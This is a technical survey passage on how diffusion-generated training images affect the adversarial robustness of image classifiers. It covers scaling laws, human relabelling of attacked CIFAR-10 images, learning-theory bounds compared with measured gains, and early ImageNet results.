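$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\big(R(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Suppose every real image is at 0 on a line and every generated image is at 1. If an attacker can move each image by less than 0.5, the two can't meet, and a classifier that separates real from generated images is always right. Beyond 0.5, it can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore 0.5 above chance over a range of 0.5, which gives an ARC of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the distance between the two distributions. Sehwag and colleagues proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance, which limits how much robustness a classifier can lose when it moves from generated to real images, is at least four times ARC.

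Under this inequality, a large ARC proves that the distributions are far apart, but a small ARC does not prove that they are close. ARC also ignores class labels, so it would not detect a generator that labelled realistic cat images "dog". The evidence for ARC is its perfect ranking of seven generators, which is impressive, but the test used one dataset and included only one diffusion model.

### Choosing among generated images

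The same real-or-generated classifier can score individual images. When Sehwag and colleagues kept the images it scored as closest to real photographs, instead of choosing at random, robust accuracy rose by an average of 0.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 0.2 points under ℓ2 attacks. These gains are small, about the same as those from label smoothing.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep easy or hard images. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* favours hard images, which lie near the boundary between classes. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) favours easy ones. Its method, EasyCore, keeps images on which the loss changes little when the input changes, because a network learns these quickly and they tend to lie away from sharp bends in the boundary. With both ordinary and adversarial training, networks trained on EasyCore's subsets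 were more robust than those trained on subsets from competing methods. However, EasyCore was designed to shrink a dataset with little computation, and the best subset of a limited set of photographs may differ from the best subset of an unlimited supply of generated images.

Selecting images can also take more compute than it saves. *PUMA* (2024) prunes the training data in Wang and colleagues' set-up, but it measures difficulty with a network that has already gone through adversarial training on the same data.

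### Scaling laws for robust training

The experiments described so far vary one factor at a time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size, number of images and image quality together, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from all three.

They used eight Wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights, and seven generator settings:

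| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Sizes of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 5, 10 and 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 5, 10 and 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 5 to 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 5, 10 and 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 5 to 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 5 to 100 million |
| EDM with discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 5 to 100 million |

In these runs the networks saw only generated images and, with rare exceptions, saw each one once. More images therefore always meant more training, unlike in Wang and colleagues' table. Bartoldson and colleagues then measured the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack. For a network with N weights, trained on D images with an FID of F, their main formula with its fitted values is

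$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. Both terms shrink slowly. For example, halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term depends only on image quality and sets a floor on the loss. Poorer images raise this floor and reduce the part of the loss that extra images can remove.

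A straight line converts the loss to accuracy under the PGD attack, which is about a point higher than under AutoAttack. For a network the size of a WRN-70-16 and the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, the formula gives:

| Images | Network term | Image term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.064 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 63% |
| 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 71% |
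| 1 billion | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.561 | 74% |
| Unlimited | 0.064 | 0 | 0.561 | 79% |
| Unlimited, with an unlimited network | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 84% |
| The same with an FID of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 90% |

Even the best of these generators would therefore hold accuracy to about 84%, however many images it supplied.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula without the six-step EDM and PFGM++ runs, and it accurately predicted the losses of those runs. The formula fitted poorly when they included the five-step images, so they also tried a more complicated one in which extra images stop helping sooner when their quality is low. That version fitted all seven settings and led to similar conclusions.

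### Spending computation well

An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Computing the attack takes the equivalent of 21 forward passes through the network and the TRADES update takes another six, while an ordinary step takes three in total. Anyone training with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger network and more images.

For high-quality images, the formula implies that network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large. For the five-step images, a simpler fit implies that more of the extra computation should go to the network, because additional poor images help less.

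By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget and more images to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

They then trained a WRN-94-16, with 366 million weights, on 500 million samples. The samples drew on 300 million different generated images, 100 million from each of the three best generators, and included one CIFAR-10 original for every seven generated images. This network reached 73.71%, and another trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%.

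Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, were more pessimistic about computation. They trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, with and without a million DDPM images. Taking the best network at each level of computation, they found

$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

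With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about three points from the same increase when accuracy is around 70%. The difference is probably because Bartoldson and colleagues' supply of images grows with the network, while Debenedetti and colleagues never had more than a million generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with computation when they used generated images. With those images, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more.

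Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result from Gowal and colleagues, who reported 63.58% for a WRN-70-16 with a million DDPM images. Using their own code for the same recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%. This gap of 3.7 points is as large as many of the gains that researchers attribute to better images or networks, so comparisons between different groups' code need caution. The gap and the lack of repeated runs also make Debenedetti and colleagues' fitted curve less certain.

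Both studies cover only Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a far wider range, from 1.2 million to about 22 billion training images, but its networks also differ in their datasets and training methods, so the effect of the number of images is hard to isolate.

### The predicted plateau

The 90% plateau is extrapolated well beyond the data. This figure requires an FID of 0, which no generator in the study achieved, and extends the line relating loss to accuracy past any network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. With the more complicated formula, the floor on the loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same line gives 87%. A plateau below 100% is also built into the formula, since it includes a floor, although the data determine how high the floor is.

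Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is nearly a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% network. The exact figure means little, because near a plateau a small change in the target greatly changes the computation required. The estimate is also for Wide ResNets trained in the usual way. The constants may differ for the ViT-L/2 that later reached 74.97%, which belongs to a different family.

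### When the attack changes what people see

A plateau below 100% makes sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

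On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 points lower than their accuracy on the unaltered ones. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named its class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked horse, for example, looks like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people would be 96.46%.

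Three people are a very small sample, and these three were colleagues who knew the dataset. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so some of their errors came from small, difficult photographs rather than the attack. However, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might mislead them on more of the images. The 90% figure is therefore not a firm limit in either direction, and its agreement with the scaling law could easily be a coincidence.

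The study shows that the benchmark causes part of the remaining error, but the network causes more of it, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still valid. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also found a large difference between networks and people. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images that reached this threshold varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy classified a narrower range of images this confidently, but even the most robust did so for vast numbers of images that no person would recognise.

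## Whether the theories predict the measured gains

On CIFAR-10, the first half-million generated images raise robust accuracy by about eight points, and the next 49.5 million add less than two. Clean accuracy also rises, and pseudo-labels work almost as well as true ones. Most theories of robust learning correctly predict the direction of these results, but none predicts their size, and several assume conditions that CIFAR-10 does not meet.

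### The Gaussian model and the size of CIFAR-10

The Gaussian model predicts that more examples improve robust accuracy and that the extra examples hardly need labels. Experiments agree with both predictions, most clearly on SVHN, where pseudo-labels improved robust accuracy nearly as much as true labels did. But in this model, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning only if the inputs have very many dimensions.

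Carmon and colleagues let n₀ be the number of labelled examples that brings ordinary error down to a third. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, robust learning then takes about

$$n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples. This is more than n₀ only if d is larger than n₀/ε⁴, and the theorem assumes that d is much larger. The model measures ε relative to a typical coordinate of θ and requires it to be below ½. At ½, the most favourable value, 1/ε⁴ is 16. If n₀ were the full 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, d would have to be far above 800,000, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values.

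Strictly speaking, n₀ is smaller than the training set, because an ordinary network needs far fewer labels to reach an error of one third. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, a classifier trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 48%. Zhang, Han and colleagues used one trained on 4,000 images, which got about 27% of its pseudo-labels wrong. So n₀ is probably between 500 and 4,000. Even if it is 500, the model predicts a gap only if d is far above 8,000. With 3,072 dimensions, n₀ would have to be far below 192.

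The table gives the model's predictions for d = 3,072 and ε = ½. The last two columns are for a learner that knows θ exactly, when every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1.

| n₀ | Examples for robust learning, as a multiple of n₀ | Lowest possible ordinary error | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | almost 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.4 | almost 0 | 1.8% |
| 192 | 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 5.8% | 22% |
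| 4,000 | 0.2 | 17% | 32% |
| 50,000 | 0.06 | 31% | 40% |

In the lower rows, the two Gaussian clouds overlap so much that even a classifier with perfect knowledge of them would make many errors. At n₀ = 50,000, no classifier could have an ordinary error below 31%, whereas real networks reach about 4% on CIFAR-10. Extra examples would still help in these cases, but the theorem does not imply that robust learning needs more of them than ordinary learning does.

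The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved is even weaker, because it divides the required number of examples by 8 log d, which is about 64 here. With 3,072 dimensions, it never requires more than n₀ examples. For n₀ = 500, it would require more than 500 examples only above about 190 million dimensions.

Using an "effective" dimension, which counts only the directions that matter, would not fix the comparison, because it would have to be larger than 3,072 and the natural candidates are smaller. Salvatore and colleagues found that real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only 10 to 20 directions. With d = 20, n₀ would have to be far below 1.25. An attacker can also change an image in directions in which photographs hardly vary, which may justify a dimension above 20, but not one above 3,072, the number of values in the image. A network's internal features are more numerous, but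 the attacker cannot change each of them by ε, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Dimension also doesn't explain why the gains differ between datasets. A million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 4.1 on SVHN, although images in all three datasets have 3,072 values.

The theory also predicts the wrong shape for the error curve. In the earlier Gaussian example, robust error fell from 57% to below 1% as the number of examples rose from 16 to 26. CIFAR-10 shows no such threshold. In the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, the part of the loss that extra images can remove shrinks only as the number of those images to the power −0.23.

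The theorem of Zhang, Peng and Yang for smooth distributions does allow such slow progress. With β = α = 1, its rate is n^(−2/(2 + d)), which matches an exponent of 0.23 if d is about 7. This is the closest an effective dimension comes to fitting the data, but the match is loose because the theorem concerns error and the scaling law concerns loss. The theorem also cannot explain why robust learning would need more images, because an attack does not slow learning in it.

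### Guarantees for every distribution

Other theorems hold for any data distribution. They bound how many examples a learner needs to do nearly as well as the best classifier in a fixed class. The usual measure of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label points on a line positive to the right of some threshold and negative to the left have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

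A class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can pick the member with the fewest training errors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also sufficient for robust learning, against any set of allowed perturbations. But the learner may have to be improper, meaning that it returns a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members. For some classes of VC dimension 1, every proper learner fails, however many examples it has.

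A small version of their construction shows why. It starts with 300 images, far enough apart that no two can be perturbed into the same image. Each classifier in the class makes exactly 100 errors, each on a perturbed version of a different one of the 300 images. No two classifiers make the same error. In the case that matters here, test images come only from the 200 images whose perturbed versions one particular classifier always gets right.

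A proper learner trained on 100 of these 200 images can choose a classifier with no flaws near those 100. The training data doesn't show which of the remaining 200 images will appear in the test, so the classifier has about 50 flaws near test images and a robust error of about 25%. A majority vote of any three classifiers has no flaws, because only one of the three is wrong at each flaw.

The general method also ends in a vote. The learner trains robust classifiers on many small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, a procedure that concentrates on the examples the current vote gets wrong. It continues until the majority is right on every allowed perturbation of every training example. For a robust error of t, this takes at most about

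$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\mathrm{VC}^*}{t}$$

examples, up to constants and logarithms. VC* is the dual VC dimension, which measures in how many ways the inputs can divide up the classifiers, and it can be exponentially larger than VC.

For linear classifiers the two are of the same order, and the VC dimension is d + 1. With the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and t = 10%, the formula gives about 94 million examples. The VC dimension of a deep network usually grows with its number of weights, which is in the tens or hundreds of millions, so the guarantee would require far more examples. The theorem shows that robust learning is possible in principle, but it cannot predict how much half a million images would improve robustness.

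In practice, the theorem suggests combining classifiers. When Rebuffi and colleagues combined two separately trained networks, robust accuracy rose by about four points. This is consistent with the theorem, but ensembles also improve ordinary classifiers, so the result is weak evidence that proper learning limits adversarial training.

### How many labels the theory requires

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, separated the number of labels from the number of inputs. They used two relatives of the VC dimension:

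- VC_U is the largest number of inputs for which the class can label whole neighbourhoods in every possible way. A neighbourhood is the set of all allowed perturbations of an input.
- RS_U, the robust shattering dimension, is less strict. Each point x needs only to lie in the neighbourhoods of two inputs, z⁺ and z⁻. For every choice of signs, some classifier must label the whole neighbourhood of z⁺ positive where the sign is positive, and that of z⁻ negative where it is negative.

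VC_U is at most RS_U, which is at most VC, but the gaps can be very large. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, with inputs of length at most 1 and an attacker who can move each input by a distance of 0.1, VC is d + 1, while VC_U is about 100 however large d is.

Attias and colleagues proved that if some classifier in the class has no robust error, about VC_U/t labelled examples are enough, provided the learner also has as many unlabelled examples as a supervised learner would need labelled ones. Their method is essentially robust self-training with one change. When the learner uses the labelled examples to choose the classifier that assigns pseudo-labels, it counts as an error every input on which a perturbation can change a classifier's answer, whatever the true label. Without this change, the number of labels needed rises from the order of VC_U to the order of VC.

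The semi-supervised method reduces only the number of labels needed. Labelled and unlabelled examples together must still number at least about RS_U/t. In an extreme case, with VC_U = 0 and RS_U = n, supervised learning needs on the order of n labels, while the semi-supervised method needs a constant number of labels and on the order of n unlabelled examples. In ordinary learning, unlabelled examples provide no comparable saving in the worst case. The theorem therefore supports the Gaussian model's conclusion that robust learning needs more inputs but not more labels, without assuming Gaussian data.

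The guarantee is weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect. Let η be the lowest robust error that any of them achieves. With about VC_U/t² labels, the same method guarantees a robust error of at most 3η + t. One η comes from the best classifier's own errors. The other two come from the pseudo-labels, which are wrong on up to about η of the examples. Those errors count once when the learner trains on the pseudo-labels and again when the resulting classifier is judged against the true labels.

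Reaching an error of η + t takes at least about RS_U/t² labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. For some classes, a learner with only about VC_U labels cannot reach an error much below 1.5η. Attias and colleagues left open which errors between 1.5η and 3η such a learner can reach.

In experiments, using pseudo-labels instead of true labels has raised robust error far less than this. On SVHN, and in the 4,000-label CIFAR-10 experiment of Uesato and colleagues, robust error was only about 1.03 times as high with pseudo-labels as with true labels. The theory explains why labels can be scarce, but its worst case is much worse than the results on photographs. It also assumes that the unlabelled examples are fresh, independent draws from the true distribution, which is approximately true of mined photographs but not of images from a generator fitted to the labelled set.

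### Complexity that grows with dimension

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, measured a class by how well it can fit random noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, to each of n training inputs zᵢ. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is

$$\mathfrak R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big]$$

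Rademacher complexity is large if, for most choices of signs, some function in the class matches them closely. By a standard theorem, the test loss of every classifier in the class exceeds its training loss by at most a multiple of this complexity plus a small remainder. The theorem also holds under attack if h is the worst-case loss within the perturbation limit.

For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues proved that the complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is never smaller than without one, and that it grows with the dimension d unless the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is bounded. The attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. If only the Euclidean length of w is limited, to W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, or 55W for a CIFAR-10 picture. Because complexity falls like 1/√n, the number of examples must grow in proportion to d to keep this part of the bound constant. They found a similar dependence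 on dimension for neural networks. In their experiments, penalising ‖w‖₁ reduced the robust generalisation error, and the gap between training and test grew with the number of input dimensions.

This may explain why the robust generalisation gap is larger than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10. But the conclusion depends on the complexity measure. Yin and colleagues note that Cullina and colleagues had analysed linear classifiers with the VC dimension instead and found that it did not increase under attack.

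The theory does little to predict the size of the gains either. The bound suggests that four times as many images should halve the gap, but for deep networks such bounds are usually too large to rule out even a gap of 100 points. The dependence on d also cannot explain why the same generator helps more on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN.

### Problems in which more data makes things worse

Two papers from the same group proved that extra training data can harm adversarially trained classifiers. Both results concern the classifiers' loss on unaltered test data, so neither shows that more data lowers robust accuracy.

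Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, compared ordinary and adversarial training in the Gaussian model. Each coordinate has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and each weight must lie between −W and W. The loss is linear: it is minus the score of the correct class, so it keeps falling as the score rises. If ε is greater than μ₀, the difference in clean loss between the two classifiers grows with every additional example. If ε is smaller, the difference eventually shrinks to zero, but first it grows, at least until the number of examples reaches

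$$\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma_0}{\mu_0}\Big)^2$$

In the earlier example with a million dimensions, μ₀ = 1, σ₀ = 20 and ε = 0.25, this is 600 examples. But with 100 examples, both classifiers already label almost every unaltered example correctly. The growing difference is in how high they score the right class, so it may not show up in accuracy at all.

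*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies how the clean loss of the adversarially trained classifier itself changes with the amount of training data and the strength of the attacker. If the attacker is weak, more data always lowers the loss. If the attacker is strong, with ε at or above the mean, more data always raises the loss past some sample size. For attackers between these two, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added, a pattern called double descent.

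The proofs in both papers use a formula for the adversarially trained weights that does not minimise the loss they define. Let u be the average of yx in one coordinate over the training examples. If u is positive but smaller than ε, the formula sets the weight to −W. With u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the worst-case loss in that coordinate, −wu + ε|w|, is 1.5 at the formula's weight of w = −1 but zero at w = 0.

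Setting such weights to zero halves the difference that Chen and colleagues calculated, but the difference still grows or shrinks under the same conditions. In the theorem of Min and colleagues, setting them to zero removes the double descent. More data still hurts if ε is above the mean, but for any smaller ε the clean loss falls steadily as examples are added.

The effect appears in some of their small simulations that do not depend on this formula. In a one-dimensional Gaussian problem with μ = σ = 1, the measured classification error rose and then fell for ε between about 0.7 and 1. For a two-dimensional support vector machine, a classifier that leaves a wide margin between classes, more data increased the test loss at ε = 0.7, even though the class means were 1 away from zero in each coordinate.

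In these problems, the perturbations are nearly as large as the signal that separates the classes, or larger. Benchmarks keep perturbations small enough that people can usually still recognise the image, and a network with 75% robust accuracy has clearly learned a signal that the attacker cannot erase. Neither paper tested images, but Chen and colleagues cited earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training on more data can lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* found the opposite on MNIST with a different initialisation.

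When extra images have lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, as with the largest set that Uesato and colleagues mined, irrelevant images are the more likely cause.

### Why clean accuracy recovers with more data

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* also gives the best theoretical explanation of why clean accuracy improves. It presents a regression problem in which the ideal function is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training still does worse than ordinary training when data are scarce.

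Each input is a real number, and the correct output is that number rounded to the nearest whole number, so the ideal function is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are exactly whole numbers, where the straight line y = x is also right. Ordinary training on a few examples finds this line, which predicts well at whole numbers outside the training set. Adversarial training requires the function to be flat around every training point. With 40 examples, it produces a staircase with many steps in the wrong places. With 25,000 examples, every step is in place, and the adversarially trained function becomes more accurate than the ordinarily trained one because it is also right on the rare inputs between whole numbers.

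Robust self-training removes most of the extra test error that adversarial training causes. An ordinary model fitted to a few labelled examples can label new whole-number inputs, and the robust model uses those labels to learn where the steps are. With 1,000 additional unlabelled inputs, its test error was about as low as that of ordinary training. But if the ideal function is a flat line instead of a staircase, adversarial training helps at every sample size, because the stable function is then the simpler one. The researchers saw the same pattern on MNIST, where adversarial training gave lower clean error than ordinary training, especially with few images.

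They trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the subsets grew. On the full training set, an ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 87.3%. They extrapolated from the trend to predict that enough data would eliminate the difference.

Later results support the direction of that prediction. The robust vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy with generated images, but the best undefended classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5%, almost four points more. The staircase is only a one-dimensional illustration, so it cannot predict how many images would close this gap, or whether any number would.

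### Network size as the bottleneck

Extra images might also help less than they could because the networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A network with a small Lipschitz constant is hard to attack because small changes to the image barely move its output. For a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, the constant is at least of order

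$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, as it does for high-dimensional Gaussian data.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The formula gives about 2 for a WRN-28-10, which has about 37 million weights, and about 0.8 for a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million. By this measure, the WRN-70-16 is large enough for a smooth fit. Yet without extra images, it is only about three points more robust than the smaller network and still misclassifies more than 40% of attacked test images. Enough weights make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one, and a smooth fit to the 50,000 training images may still be wrong on new images.

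The law does not cover networks trained on 50 million generated images, because it applies to networks that fit all their training examples and these do not. Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy falls as generated images are added. If the 50 million images did count as examples, nd would be 154 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any network in these experiments.

The law's general claim that larger datasets need larger networks agrees with the scaling study of Bartoldson and colleagues, in which the best network size and number of images grow at about the same rate. But parameter count alone does not predict robustness, since their WRN-82-8 and the ViT-B/2 of Wu and colleagues both beat a much larger WRN-70-16.

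The requirement of nd parameters may also be too strict for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough on general distributions. For CIFAR-10, that is about 50,000, up to a constant. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which connects these laws to robust generalisation, describes later extensions to common classification losses and a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, barely above its value of 1 for a single example. So without an assumption like isoperimetry, that bound gives almost no reason to think that network size limits robustness.

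### Recent theorems about synthetic training data

The theories above assume that extra images are new draws from the true distribution. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 cover synthetic images, but they bound ordinary error rather than adversarial error.

In *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025) bounded the test loss of a classifier trained on a few real images and many synthetic ones. They divided the space of images into regions and wrote the bound as a sum of terms. One term is the loss on synthetic data, and another is the average difference between the network's outputs on real and synthetic images in the same region. A third, which they call local robustness, is the average difference between its outputs on a training image and on other images in that region. The bound is smaller when the synthetic images are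 varied and close to the real ones. It requires only that the network's outputs be similar on the two kinds of image, even if the images themselves are far apart.

Local robustness in this sense is an average over typical images, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. If a network gives identical outputs on every natural image in a region, but each of those images has one adversarial perturbation, the network has perfect local robustness and zero robust accuracy there.

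Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, gave conditions under which synthetic training succeeds or can fail, assuming that real and synthetic images follow the same labelling rule. If the generator produces every kind of real image, and none too much more rarely than it occurs in reality, training on synthetic images works almost as well as training on real ones. Apart from a floor set by the network's limits, the bound on excess error falls like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training images, so halving the part above the floor takes 16 times as many images. Under a weaker condition, which requires only that the average squared ratio of real to synthetic frequencies be finite, the power is −1/8 and halving takes 256 times as many.

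If the generator misses some real images, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and wrong on every image the generator misses. This can happen even if the real and synthetic distributions are arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance. It is consistent with the theorem of Sehwag and colleagues, which uses that distance to bound average robustness rather than error. A classifier that is right on one image and wrong on another a tiny distance away has almost no robustness at either.

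Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that works on synthetic images but fails on real ones. They used four current image generators to recreate photographs from eight ImageNet classes, producing 32,200 pictures, and trained a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and up to 99.25% on real ones. Another network could tell real from synthetic images with very high accuracy, which suggests that the generators miss much of the real distribution. But when the researchers trained 90 architectures on synthetic images in the normal way, those with lower synthetic error usually had lower real error too, so ordinary training does not seem to produce classifiers that fail like this.

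They recovered a guarantee for classifiers whose outputs cannot change too quickly. If a network's score at a correctly classified synthetic image is 0.6 and can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, its answer is the same everywhere within 3 units. If the correct label is also constant over that distance, the network is right on every real image there. The excess error is at most the chance that a real image lies outside all such regions.

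The same reasoning applies to attacks, although Odunlami and colleagues did not extend it to them. If an attacker can move an image by 1 unit, every real image within 2 units of that synthetic one is safe, because no attack can move it out of the region. This may help explain why generated images suit adversarial training, since each generated image covers more of the space around it when the network is stable over larger distances. To predict results on CIFAR-10 this way, we would need to know how far unseen photographs are from generated images and how fast a real network's scores can change.

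### Predictions and measurements compared

The table includes the regression model of Xing and colleagues, in which a generator adds no information but can bring useful assumptions to training.

| Theory | Prediction for extra images | Measurement | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Robust learning needs more inputs but few more labels, if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴ | Pseudo-labels nearly match true labels on SVHN; CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition on d | Right direction; no valid prediction of size |
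| Montasser and colleagues | Enough examples allow robust learning, sometimes only by combining classifiers | Combining two networks adds about four points | Too general to test |
| Attias and colleagues | Unlabelled inputs replace labels, with up to three times the lowest robust error | Pseudo-labels raise robust error by about 3% of its value | Right direction; far too pessimistic |
| Yin and colleagues | The robust generalisation gap grows with dimension and shrinks with more data | The gap is large on CIFAR-10, but gains differ between datasets of equal dimension | Partial |
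| Chen and colleagues; Min and colleagues | More data can raise clean loss, or widen its gap to ordinary training, under strong attacks | The clean-accuracy gap shrinks with more CIFAR-10 images | Not seen at benchmark limits |
| Staircase problem | More data, labelled or not, restores clean accuracy | Generated images add 6.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Good on direction |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Smooth fitting of more data needs larger networks | Larger networks add two to three points; a million EDM images add eight to nine | Partial; size is not the main limit |
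| Xing and colleagues | A generator can help without new information | Gains of nine points on CIFAR-10 but under two on TinyImageNet without outside photographs | Right direction; proved for simple models |
| Nguyen and colleagues; Odunlami and colleagues | Synthetic images help if they are close to real ones and cover them well | Better generators usually give higher robust accuracy | Plausible; the theorems cover only ordinary error |

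## Whether the gains hold for larger images, other attacks and stricter tests

Generated images also improve robustness on ImageNet, but less reliably than on CIFAR-10. They added less than one point in the main experiment of 2021 and three to five points in 2026. The gains carry over only partly to attacks that the network was not trained against. Certified accuracy, which no attack can lower, rises by about two to nine points on CIFAR-10.

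### ImageNet and other kinds of data

Gowal and colleagues trained residual networks on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255, with and without five million images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin made the same comparison with four million images from LightningDiT, a newer diffusion model also trained on ImageNet. They used a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B, a recent type of convolutional network.

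| Network | Source | Epochs | Robust accuracy without generated images | Robust accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gowal and colleagues | 200 | 42.57% | 42.75% |
| ResNet-152 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 | 40.04% | 42.31% |
| ResNet-152 | Gowal and colleagues | 200 | 44.44% | 45.30% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | Huang, Chen and Lin | 100 | 51.62% | 54.88% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | Huang, Chen and Lin | 100 | 49.40% | 54.34% |

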